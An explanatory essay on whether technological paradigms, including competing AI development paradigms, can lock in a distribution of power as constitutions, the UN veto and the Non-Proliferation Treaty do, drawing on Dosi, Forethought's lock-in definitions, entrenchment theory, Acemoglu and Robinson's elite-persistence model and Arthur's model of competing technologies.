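# Whether technological paradigms can lock in a distribution of power, as governance arrangements do

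## What it means for a distribution of power to be locked in

Something is locked in when it could once have turned out in several ways but has become very hard to change. Economists mostly use the term for technologies, while political scientists and philosophers use it for institutions, regimes and values. Both uses are relevant to whether a way of building technology can keep power in the same hands for as long as a constitution or a treaty can.

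Under the Charter of the United Nations, five states can veto decisions of the Security Council, and they can also block any amendment that would remove the veto. The Charter names these states, so it is clear who gains from the rule. The QWERTY keyboard has lasted since the 1870s without a treaty to protect it. Almost everyone who types in English uses it, though hardly any of them chose it. But it is hard to name a person or company that QWERTY keeps in power.

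Claims about artificial intelligence fall somewhere between these two cases. Some people expect power to stay spread out if the world comes to build on AI models that anyone can download, while others expect a few firms to keep control if the best models need enormous data centres. Both groups are claiming that a technology can lock in a distribution of power, as the Charter does.

### Power and the rules that assign it

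Power is the ability to get one's way against resistance. A distribution of power is how much of this ability each person, firm and state has relative to the others. A firm can therefore grow every year and still lose power if its rivals grow faster.

A governance arrangement is a set of formal or informal rules and offices that determines who may decide what. Examples include a constitution and an unwritten understanding inside a ruling party about who leads next. Writers on AI often include more in the term "governance". *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, uses Allan Dafoe's definition, in which AI governance includes the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, as well as the aspiration that these lead to good decisions. A definition used to study lock-in must leave out that aspiration,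 because a bad arrangement can last as long as a good one.

De jure power is assigned by rules, while de facto power comes from wealth, force or organisation, whatever the rules are. People often have one without the other. A town council may have full legal authority over a factory's planning permission and still give way whenever the owner mentions moving elsewhere. A technology does not assign legal authority, so if it fixes a distribution of power, most of that power will be de facto. Counting only legal authority would therefore rule out technological lock-in by definition.

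### Technological paradigms and trajectories

The best-known account of how technologies come to follow a path is *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, by the economist Giovanni Dosi (1982). Dosi borrowed the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who had used it for the shared examples and assumptions that scientists in a field work within. A technological paradigm is a shared pattern for solving selected problems, using selected scientific principles and materials. Dosi also counted the industry that grows up around this pattern as part of the paradigm. Engineers then make progress along a technological trajectory, whose outer limits are "defined by the nature of the paradigm itself" (quoted in Kembery).

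Dosi was arguing against two simpler theories: that buyers' demand determines the direction of technology, and that science drives it regardless of the economy. According to the STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of the article, he held that economic and institutional forces help select which paradigm becomes established, but he could not offer a model to predict which one will. He also allowed that the similarity between science and technology might be tenuous.

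*Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) gives an example from electronics. Early electronic equipment controlled currents with thermionic valves, which are sealed vacuum tubes. Engineers tried to improve the valves' heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. When solid-state components (the transistor and its descendants) arrived, heat loss became less important and miniaturisation far more important, and engineers began to judge progress by different criteria. Dosi and Nelson reserve the term "radical innovation" for this kind of paradigm change, and call progress along an existing trajectory "normal", however large or fast it is. By this definition, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two or three years is normal progress, even though it continued for decades.

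In this theory, a paradigm covers a fairly narrow technology, such as the semiconductor or the internal combustion engine, rather than the whole age of electricity. Products developed within the same paradigm don't have to be alike; drug makers share search methods, but the molecules they find have little in common.

Dosi and Nelson infer that technological trajectories exist from the way designs cluster. If technology were perfectly malleable, they reason, customers with different tastes, in countries with different prices, would make designs ever more varied. They report that researchers have found orderly paths nearly every time they have looked, from the DC-3 to the Airbus A380 and from crucible steel to the basic oxygen process. This evidence is suggestive but limited. Dosi and Nelson concede that production processes have been studied much less than products, and an analyst who starts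 from the designs that survived will tend to see a line leading up to them.

One way a technology could keep people unequal, without any rule requiring it, is by depending on knowledge that is hard to copy. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, argue that a firm with an inferior technique may not adopt a better one because it does not know how. Much technical knowledge is tacit, meaning that people hold it through practice and cannot fully write it down, just as two cooks can follow the same recipe and get different results. A leading firm can therefore stay ahead for a long time without a patent, while firms of similar skill can imitate each other quickly even where patents exist.

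### Three definitions of lock-in

In ordinary speech, a locked-in state is one that nobody can leave. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) describes lock-in similarly, as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman object to this definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which argues that advanced AI could let institutions last for millions of years. Their objection is that whether a change is possible depends on who might make it and what options they have, which is often hard to specify, especially for beings designed not to want the change.

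The philosopher William MacAskill raises an objection that bears more directly on power. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that people at the top of an entrenched regime often could change it but won't. A dictator could call a free election tomorrow, so his regime is not locked in under the strict definition, yet regimes like his are among the main things anyone would want the term to cover.

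Under another definition, which considers probability rather than ability, a state of society is locked in if it will very probably persist for a long time. Forethought's 2023 report assesses that probability from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. The report adds that an institution can be stable against some disturbances but not others. For example, it might withstand everything except a change of mind among a few particular people. The Security Council veto fits this description fairly well.

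Lock-in is hard to define because it depends on what counts as the same state. Under a loose description, such as "some people have more power than others", the same state has persisted for all of recorded history. If the description is too exact, a society that alternates between boom and bust forever doesn't qualify, because its condition keeps changing. MacAskill makes both objections in his Forethought essay and adds a third, which he thinks is more important. He argues that some moments settle how things will eventually turn out even though a great deal changes afterwards. His example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after someone builds superintelligent AI. Which country wins could matter a great deal even in the distant future, though the winner's system of government might change dramatically over time.

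Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of uncertainty rather than persistence. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial chance afterwards. Suppose that four firms each have about a one-in-four chance of eventually controlling a market, and that after some decision one of them has a 95% chance. On this definition, the decision locked in the outcome, even if that firm takes another ten years to gain control.

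This definition also has drawbacks. Forethought acknowledges in its 2023 report that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's best guess in place from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and would still listen to a new argument. There is also no agreed measure of how much uncertainty is "notable", or how large a fall in it is "significant". Applied to power, the definition would count a constitution as a case of lock-in if it made it nearly certain that rival parties would alternate in office for centuries. That seems right, though it looks odd at first. The constitution would have fixed the pattern of power but left open who holds it at any one time, and a good definition should distinguish the two.

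MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available, but that it also shows why the term is awkward. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. If lock-in is only a large and predictable amount of path dependence, with no sharp line between the two, then the word suggests a definite moment of locking that may never occur. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which applies when an effect could easily have failed to occur, its expected duration is a meaningful fraction of the lifetime of civilisation, and it changes the expected value of the future.

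MacAskill chose those conditions to answer people who believe that, unless humans go extinct, the effects of present actions fade over very long periods. The question of who will control AI in 2050 covers a much shorter period and doesn't require judging the value of the distant future. He also says that he cares more about whether values persist than about whether a particular individual or regime does, but for a question about power, the individual or regime matters more. His point that lock-in comes in degrees still applies. Lock-in is strong path dependence, which means that far fewer long-run outcomes are likely after some moment than before it.

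### From a locked-in path to locked-in power

The argument that a technology locks in a distribution of power has two steps. The first is path lock-in, meaning that the technology has become hard to leave. The second is power lock-in, meaning that the technology has made the distribution of power hard to change. It is easy to establish path lock-in and then write as if one had also established power lock-in.

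Path lock-in and power lock-in can each occur without the other. The QWERTY layout is an example of path lock-in alone. Remington began selling typewriters with it in the 1870s, and it is now on billions of phones, but the old typewriter makers have no say over phones. The American telephone company AT&T is an example of the opposite. It dominated the country's telephone service when valves amplified its long-distance calls, and it still did after transistors replaced them. Since its dominance outlasted the valve paradigm, that paradigm can hardly have secured it. Regulation is a more likely explanation, because regulators kept most competitors out for decades, and the settlement of an antitrust case finally broke the company up in 1984.

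Dosi saw some connection between the two links from the start, remarking in the 1982 article that the establishment of a paradigm often brings "oligopolistic stabilization", meaning that a few large firms settle in. This supports the idea that paths shape power, but it doesn't establish that power is locked in, because an industry can have four dominant firms in every decade and a different four each time.

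### Open-weight, open-source and decentralised

Kembery applies Dosi's scheme to AI and describes a "Big Compute" paradigm. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models, and models trained with more of it typically perform better. On this account, the strongest models therefore come from the few companies that can afford huge data centres, and those companies keep the details secret, while governments can easily see where the data centres are. He contrasts this with a "Proliferation" paradigm, in which many more people can build or run capable models because the models are smaller, easier to hide, easier to augment, decentralised or open-weight. Writing in July 2024, he presented the second paradigm as an emerging trend whose timing was unclear.

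The last two items on his list are different things, and people confuse both of them with a third, open-source.

An AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. A model is open-weight if the developer publishes these numbers, so that others can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer may still keep the training data and code secret.

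"Open-source" is an older term from software, and it requires more than "open-weight" does. It means that the source code is public under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is to publish the training code along with the weights, and enough about the data for a skilled outsider to build something similar. How much about the data is enough is disputed. Many writers treat the two terms as interchangeable; Kembery's abstract has "open-sourced" where his list has "open-weight". But the difference is roughly that an open-source release includes the method for making the model as well as the model itself. If Cimoli and Dosi are right about tacit knowledge, outsiders would still need more than the published method to build a similar model.

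A decentralised system has no single operator. Examples include email, because thousands of organisations run their own mail servers, blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain jointly, and training runs spread over machines that belong to many owners. A model can have open weights without being decentralised. One company can train it in its own data centre and decide alone whether to make a better version, and most users may then reach the model through one or two cloud providers. Decentralised training also doesn't guarantee open weights, because the participants could keep the finished model to themselves.

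### Four questions for every case

The same questions can be put to a charter, a keyboard or an AI model.

1. What is fixed? It may be a technical path, or the shape of a distribution (a few strong, many weak), or the particular names at the top. With QWERTY it is a layout and nobody's position. With the Security Council veto it is five names.

2. What holds it in place? Candidates include law, force, habit, the cost of switching and know-how that rivals lack. Several usually operate at once, and where a law and a technology both protect the same firm, the firm's survival is poor evidence about the technology.

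3. How long does it last? Ten years at the top is a long time for a software company and no time at all for a constitution, so a bare number of years means little without something to compare it with.

4. What undoes it? A better technology can end a path and leave the same company in charge, as the transistor did in American telephony. A court can break up the company and leave the telephones working as before. And if nobody can name anything that would undo an arrangement, it may be very deeply locked in, or it may be that nobody has tried hard enough to find out.

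## How governance arrangements entrench themselves

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes entrenchment from longevity. An arrangement is entrenched only if something makes it harder to change than it would otherwise be, so that it can survive after most people would prefer something else. Long life alone doesn't prove entrenchment, since most laws last because people still want them. Laws against murder, for example, are very old but need no special protection from repeal.

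The meaning of "harder than otherwise" is less clear. The American law professors Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs describe two standards in common use. One compares the arrangement with what a present majority would choose, and the other compares how hard it is to remove with how hard it was to create. The United States Constitution is entrenched by the first standard but may not be by the second, because its founders also needed large majorities to adopt it.

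Levinson and Sachs call entrenchment formal when it works through legal rules about elections, legislation or constitutional amendment. Functional entrenchment changes who has the numbers, money or position to defend the arrangement, without changing those rules. Suppose a coalition in Congress expects to lose its majority soon and wants its climate policy to survive. It could seek a constitutional amendment or tilt the election rules in its favour. It could also create tradable emissions permits, whose owners would lose money if a later Congress repealed the policy, or drive polluting companies abroad, where they would have less influence over American politics.

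### Formal barriers to change

Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any of the five can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven seats to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five had ratified the change by 1965. The new seats came without a veto, so the five gave up fairly little. No amendment has removed or weakened the veto.

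The UN Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics among the five permanent members of the Security Council. The government in Beijing took over the Chinese seat in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet one in 1991, both without an amendment. Article 108 has protected the five seats for eight decades, but it did not prevent the government in Taipei from losing China's seat.

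Some constitutions make certain provisions unamendable. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish the country's division into federal states. Albert (2017), in *Constitutional Handcuffs*, places such clauses at the far end of a scale that runs from provisional to permanent entrenchment. A country can still remove even a permanent clause by replacing the whole constitution.

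### Control over who chooses the rulers

People in office can also change the rules for removing them. After the American Civil War, Republicans in Congress gave Black men in the South the vote, partly on principle and partly because they expected to gain from it. After federal troops withdrew, Southern Democrats used violence, fraud, poll taxes and literacy tests to stop nearly all Black citizens, and many poor white ones, from voting. The Democrats who benefited then controlled the legislatures that could have repealed the taxes and tests, and the exclusion lasted into the 1960s.

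Milder forms of entrenchment are still common. American parties that control a state government often draw electoral districts in their own favour. Levinson and Sachs cite research by Nicholas Stephanopoulos, who found that these parties' maps gave them on average six per cent more seats than their opponents' maps would have.

The political scientist Paul Pierson gave a more general account in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). A party that wins office can use its authority to change the rules in its favour, which makes its next victory more likely, so a small early advantage can grow into a large one. Pierson took the idea of self-reinforcement from economists. He thought it was often stronger in politics than in markets because voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result, politicians rarely plan far beyond the next election, and people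 who design political institutions often deliberately make them hard to change.

### Policies that create their own defenders

Congress could abolish Social Security, the American public pension programme, with an ordinary law. But the programme, which dates from 1935, created a large group of people who receive pensions or have paid towards one, and politicians are reluctant to anger them. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme.

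Social Security might also have lasted because people like it. Levinson and Sachs acknowledge this, and say that if that were the whole explanation, the programme would be no more entrenched than the law against murder. Their definition also excludes a harder case, in which people came to like public pensions because they grew up with them, so the programme helped to produce the majority that now supports it. Counting such changes of preference as entrenchment would make the concept very broad, but excluding them may miss one of the strongest ways an arrangement lasts.

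A government can also weaken the people who would oppose it. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. The leader of the state senate said openly that less union money would make it harder for President Obama to win re-election. (He won anyway, and carried Wisconsin.)

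In *Entrenchment* (2019), the sociologist Paul Starr traces similar processes back to the European aristocracy. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits the family's land undivided, so the estate stays large enough to support the family's political influence in the next generation. Starr distinguishes such "strategic" entrenchment from lock-in through the costs of change, which can occur without anyone planning it.

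### Coordination and coercion

A president who commands an army can ignore the text of a constitution. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, follow earlier political scientists in treating a successful constitution as a coordination device. If a president breaks the rules, a citizen who resists alone achieves nothing and may go to prison, but the president might have to back down if everyone resisted together. Because nobody knows what the others will do, each person's safest choice is to give in.

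A written rule can help people out of this trap by making a breach obvious. If the constitution limits presidents to two terms, everyone can recognise a third term as a violation and expect others to recognise it too. A president who foresees resistance may not seek one. Zachary Elkins and his colleagues argue that this works best when people know and respect the rules, which becomes more likely as a constitution ages. Every constitution so far has depended on people to enforce it, although some writers expect that AI systems could one day do so.

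Rulers can use force to hold an arrangement in place with little regard for its rules. Elkins and colleagues describe how the generals of Burma, now Myanmar, hand-picked the drafters of a constitution. The generals excluded the party that had won 80 per cent of the seats at the previous election. The 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the armed forces and required more than three-quarters of all members to approve major amendments, so the soldiers could block any of them. This veto was as strong as the one in Article 108, but the army still seized power when its allies lost the 2020 election heavily.

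### How an elite can lose legal power and keep its advantages

The abolition of slavery ended Southern planters' legal power over their workers, and for a time Black men could also vote. Yet the South kept its large plantations, low wages and coercive labour practices until well into the twentieth century. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) uses a mathematical model to explain how a large change in de jure power can have so little effect.

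The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson imagine a society with a small elite of *M* people and a much larger number of citizens, *L*. Each citizen produces output worth *A*. In a competitive labour market, workers receive all of it as wages and the elite earn nothing from employing them. Under labour repression, a fraction *δ* of output is lost to inefficiency and the workers receive only a share *λ* of the rest. Each member of the elite then receives:

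(1 − *λ*)(1 − *δ*)*AL* / *M*

Suppose there are 10 landowners and 1,000 workers, and each worker produces 100. If repression wastes a tenth of the output and leaves workers 60 per cent of what remains, each worker's income falls from 100 to 54, while each landowner's rises from 0 to 3,600. The workers together lose more than the landowners gain, but one landowner has about 78 times as much at stake as one worker, which is why only the elite in the model spend money to gain political power.

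Each period of the model then runs as follows.

1. The society begins as either a democracy or a nondemocracy.
2. Each member of the elite decides how much to spend on de facto power, which could mean lobbying, bribery, capturing a political party or paying for violence.
3. Chance determines how well the citizens organise. Their power from this source is *ω*. In a democracy they also have a fixed advantage, *η*, which represents their de jure power.
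4. If the elite have at least as much power as the citizens, they impose labour repression and make the society a nondemocracy for the next period. Otherwise, the citizens choose competitive wages and democracy.

If each of the *M* members of the elite spends *θ*, and each unit of spending buys *φ* units of power, the elite's total power is *φMθ*. They win in a nondemocracy if this total is at least *ω*, but in a democracy they need at least *ω* + *η*.

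It might seem that the elite must therefore win less often in a democracy. But each member keeps spending until one more pound would bring an expected benefit of just one pound. The prize for winning is the same in both regimes: the profits of repression now, and a better starting position next time. If a pound also buys the same amount of power in both, the elite stop spending at the same probability of victory. This requires:

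*θ* in a democracy = *θ* in a nondemocracy + *η* / (*φM*)

The landowners' extra spending exactly cancels the citizens' legal advantage. If *η* is 20 and *φ* is 1, each of the ten landowners spends 2 more. The society switches between democracy and nondemocracy, but labour repression is equally likely in both. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result "invariance".

A moderately stronger democracy can make the elite more likely to win. The larger the citizens' advantage, the more the elite will have to spend in any future democracy, so the more they will spend now to avoid one. But if the advantage is large enough, investing in power may no longer be worthwhile for the elite, and democracy can become permanent. For some values of the model's parameters both outcomes are possible, and which one occurs may depend on what people expect.

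Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a version of the model in which overthrowing a democracy takes more power than influencing its economic policy. The elite then invest heavily in the hope of overthrowing it. They often fail, but their investment is large enough to get them their preferred economic policy, and under the model's assumptions they get it more often in a democracy than in a nondemocracy. Acemoglu and Robinson call this outcome "captured democracy".

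Exact invariance, in which the elite win equally often with or without democracy, holds only if each unit of spending costs the same, democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' power, and money buys as much influence in both regimes. If democracy makes bribery or intimidation less effective, the elite still win sometimes under it, but less often. This weaker result is more plausible. Acemoglu and Robinson use the South to illustrate the model but do not test it statistically on that case or any other.

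Acemoglu and Robinson also assume in their model that the same people remain the elite. They acknowledge that after independence in much of Africa, and in parts of Latin America, a new elite replaced the old one and adopted its worst practices. The distribution of power in those countries kept its shape even though different people were at the top.

An elite in this model can lose its hold for reasons unrelated to the constitution. Acemoglu and Robinson expect repression to be more profitable in plantation agriculture than in industries that depend on machinery and skills, so a change in how people produce things could give an elite less reason to fight for control. Reforms also work better when they reduce both the elite's profits and its legal power. England's revolution of 1688, for example, strengthened Parliament and led to the end of old trading monopolies.

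### How long constitutions last

Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead should not govern the living, and proposed that constitutions expire after nineteen years, a figure he took from actuarial tables. Elkins and colleagues report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last longer than that.

A 2007 paper used the constitutional history of every independent state from 1789 to 2006, except the United Kingdom. A document counted as a constitution if its text called it one (or a "basic" or "fundamental" law), if its text declared it the highest law, or if it changed the basic pattern of authority by creating or suspending an executive or legislature. A constitution ended when the state replaced or formally suspended it. Changes made through its amendment procedure counted as amendments, however extensive they were.

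Elkins and colleagues counted 792 constitutions. States had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, while 192 were still in force. Nobody knows how long those 192 will last, so the researchers used a survival model, the method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They estimated that more than half of constitutions last less than twenty years. Another version of the paper gives the mean lifespan as 17 years.

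The average lifespan of a constitution varies greatly between regions. The University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007) reported early averages of about 10 years for Africa and 12.4 for Latin America. Brian Christopher Jones, a legal scholar at the University of Liverpool, later found a mean of 43 years across Western Europe, the United States and Canada. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years by 2014, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

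These figures measure how long a constitution lasts, which can differ greatly from how long a distribution of power lasts. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions between 1844 and the time of the study, more than any other country, yet Elkins and colleagues describe its government as authoritarian throughout. In Chile, by contrast, General Pinochet's 1980 constitution outlived his dictatorship and, with many amendments, became the constitution of a democracy. Overall, only about half of constitutional replacements came within three years of a change of regime.

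Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions lasted longer if they were easier to amend. They reason that a leader who finds a rule inconvenient has less reason to discard the whole document if there is a legal way to change the rule. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton partly attribute the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution to its flexibility, though, as The Local points out, Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published their paper.

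### Whether strict amendment rules make a difference

Ginsburg and Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), found that a country's "amendment culture", meaning its shared attitudes to changing its constitution, was a better predictor of how often it amended its constitution than the strictness of its amendment rule. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

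That measure is open to doubt. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, by the constitutional scholar Richard Albert, applies it to the United States, whose previous constitution was the Articles of Confederation. Nobody managed to amend the Articles, so the measure implies that American culture is extremely resistant to amendment. But every state had to agree to any amendment, and attempts failed because one or two states refused. In this case, at least, the measure of culture reflects a strict earlier rule.

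In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, George Tsebelis reaches the opposite conclusion for democracies. He argues that strict rules keep amendments rare, but countries with lax rules may amend often or hardly ever, so a study that looks for one average relationship can miss the effect. Once he allowed for this and for the significance of each amendment, he found that strict rules did reduce change. His account seems the more convincing of the two, and it would explain why earlier studies disagreed. It also fits the finding about lifespans, since a rule that prevents amendments may encourage people to replace the constitution instead.

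### A treaty that froze a technological distribution

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970, sets out which countries may have nuclear weapons. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, though China had met the deadline by only a little over two years. A country that tested its first bomb after that date could never qualify, however large its arsenal became.

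Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members other than the five nuclear-weapon states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology, and all members undertook to negotiate towards disarmament. Any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states, much as amendments to the UN Charter do. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. The states without nuclear weapons gave up the option of letting the treaty lapse, which had been one of their few means of putting pressure on the five.

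The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, but by the usual count nine states now have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. India first tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, while Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India has gained some of the benefits of recognition while remaining outside the treaty. In 2008, the countries that control most nuclear exports agreed to let it buy civilian nuclear technology.

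Only four more countries have become nuclear powers in almost sixty years, far fewer than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since many countries that could have built a bomb also had a powerful ally to protect them. The treaty was also easier to enforce because enriched uranium and plutonium are difficult to produce, and inspectors can measure how much a country has. A similar cut-off date would be much harder to enforce for something that people can copy and send to one another.

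### What ends entrenched arrangements

Constitutions often end around the time of a war, foreign occupation, the break-up of a state or a change of regime. Japan's 1946 constitution, for example, followed its defeat in the Second World War. Saint-Paul's discussion of Starr's book (*Book Review*, 2022) suggests that entrenchment may help cause such crises. If the balance of power in society shifts while the rules stay the same, pressure for change builds and sometimes leads to violence.

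Elkins and colleagues found that wars and other shocks raised the risk that a constitution would end. They counted the crises that constitutions survived as well as those that ended them, because looking only at the second group could exaggerate the importance of crises. But a constitution can end without a crisis. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another.

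Functional entrenchment can end when the people defending an arrangement no longer have a stake in it or can no longer defend it. In the American South, federal law restored Black citizens' right to vote in the 1960s. By then, millions of Black workers had moved north, and machines were picking much of the cotton. The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that mechanisation had reduced planters' need for cheap, dependent labour and so given them less reason to resist federal policy. If they are right, a new technology helped end a distribution of power that the abolition of slavery had left largely in place.

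The four questions about what is fixed, what holds it, how long it lasts and what undoes it have different answers for different arrangements:

| Arrangement | What is fixed | What holds it in place | How long | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council veto | Five permanent seats | Article 108, and the five states' own strength | Since 1945 | Agreement by all five, or the collapse of the UN |
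| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A legal list of five states and, less firmly, the number with weapons | Law, alliances and the difficulty of making the materials | Since 1970 | Withdrawal, or more states arming outside it |
| Social Security | Pension rights for a large group | Voters who receive or expect a pension | Since 1935 | A loss of support among those voters |
| Southern labour system after slavery | A wide gap in power between planters and workers | Violence, exclusion from voting and limits on workers' movement | About a century | Migration, machinery and federal law |
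| A typical national constitution | Offices and procedures | People's expectation that others will resist a breach | Half last no more than 19 years | War, a change of regime or an ambitious leader |

In the four longest-lasting cases, the people who benefit have been able to defend the arrangement themselves, with a veto, a large bloc of votes or control of the local police. A technology assigns no legal authority, so it could entrench its beneficiaries for as long only if it gave them the wealth, organisation or force to defend their position. Southern planters used such resources to defend theirs after they lost the legal right to own their workers.

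## Models and laboratory tests of how a technology becomes hard to leave

Unlike an entrenched constitution, which usually has defenders, a technology can become hard to leave even if nobody defends it, because each new user may do better by choosing what earlier users chose. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. One cause is that engineers learn from a technology's users how to improve it, as they did with early supersonic aircraft. Another is the network effect, where a technology is worth more to each user when more people use it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopaedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway gains more from a gauge when more of the lines it connects with use it.

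The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the best-known model of this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989, according to the Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur*.

### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete machine, and nobody owns either. People enter the market one at a time, each when an old machine breaks down, so they cannot put off the choice. They pick whichever technology benefits them more at that moment and keep it for good. Half of them, the R adopters, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S adopters, prefer B. Everyone also gains a fixed amount for each person who has already chosen the same technology.

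Suppose that *m* people have chosen A so far and *n* have chosen B. Let *p* be the extra value that an R adopter sees in A, apart from its popularity, and *q* the extra value that an S adopter sees in B. Each earlier adopter adds *r* to the payoff of an R adopter and *s* to that of an S adopter. Leaving out any value that A and B have in common, the payoffs are:

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
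|---|---|---|
| R (prefers A) | *p* + *rm* | *rn* |
| S (prefers B) | *sm* | *q* + *sn* |

An S adopter abandons B for A when *sm* is greater than *q* + *sn*, which is the same as:

*m* − *n* > *q* / *s*

An R adopter abandons A for B when:

*n* − *m* > *p* / *r*

Only the lead in adopters matters, not the total number of users. Suppose each type's natural preference is worth 2 and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. Both barriers are then at a lead of 2 / 0.1 = 20. If 60 people have chosen A and 45 have chosen B, an S adopter gets 6 from A and 6.5 from B, and still chooses B. At 70 and 49, the same adopter gets 7 from A and 6.9 from B, and chooses A. R adopters already prefer A, so everyone chooses it from then on and its lead can only grow.

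Until that happens, the lead goes up by one whenever an R adopter arrives and down by one whenever an S adopter does. It behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets a pound on each toss of a fair coin, a comparison that *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, uses to work out the odds. The lead first reaches 20, in one direction or the other, after 400 adoptions on average. The reason is that if the lead is *d*, its square after the next adoption is either (*d* + 1)² or (*d* − 1)², and these average *d*² + 1. Each adoption therefore adds one to the expected square of the lead, and the square has to reach 20², or 400. (At exactly 20 the payoffs are equal, so strictly the lead must reach 21, which takes 441 adoptions on average.)

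If the barriers are equal and neither technology has a head start, each has an even chance of winning. If A begins with ten users and B with none, A's chance rises to 75 per cent, because it is 10 steps from winning and 30 from losing. A single buyer who orders 21 units of A before anyone else arrives settles the contest. A also does better if the people who prefer it do so more strongly than the people who prefer B. If the preference of R adopters, who prefer A, were worth 6 instead of 2, B would need a lead of 60 to win them over, and A would again have a 75 per cent chance.

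Arthur pointed out some consequences that economists found uncomfortable. Someone who knew every payoff could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. The winner may not be the better technology. A small subsidy also stops working once the market has tipped. When A leads by 100, an S adopter gains 10 from A's popularity and gives up 2 by not choosing B, so a subsidy for B of less than 8 changes no one's choice. A subsidy of more than 12 would make everyone choose B and, if it lasted, would drive A out instead. It is therefore hard for a government to keep both technologies in use.

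Lock-in does not happen when a technology becomes less attractive as it spreads. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive once engineers have dammed the best rivers, so it shares the market with other sources of energy. The order in which people adopt the technologies then has little effect on the final shares.

The model fits the definition of lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about the long run, because two outcomes are equally likely at the start and only one remains after hundreds of adoptions. But it shows only path lock-in. Since nobody owns A or B, nobody gains power over anyone else when A wins.

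### What the model needs

Lock-in requires the benefit of popularity to keep growing. If it stopped growing once a technology had 15 adopters, popularity could never add more than 1.5 to a payoff, which is less than the natural preference of 2. Every R adopter would choose A, every S adopter would choose B, and the two technologies would share the market indefinitely. Arthur acknowledged this condition, which matters in practice because many technologies improve quickly at first and slowly later.

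Adopters in the model also ignore what later adopters will do. This is reasonable if they benefit only from improvements already made, but less so for a telephone or a railway gauge, where a buyer gains from people who join later and so has a reason to guess what they will choose. Arthur expected such guesses to make lock-in more likely, because a widespread belief that one technology will win can be enough to make it win.

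The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They take a numerical example from Arthur's 1989 paper in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster and overtakes A's after thirty adoptions. They argue that if people know these figures and expect more than thirty adopters, they can all see that B will be better and choose it from the start. That is possible, but if each person expects the others to choose A, choosing A is also sensible, because people can know that B would be better for everyone without knowing what the others will do. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that the result depends on what one assumes about expectations.

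Their point about coordination is stronger. Someone who knows B is better can make money by helping people choose it. For example, the owner of B could pay the first thirty users to join and recover the cost from later ones. Arthur excluded this by assuming that both technologies were free for all to use and that nobody could manipulate their prices.

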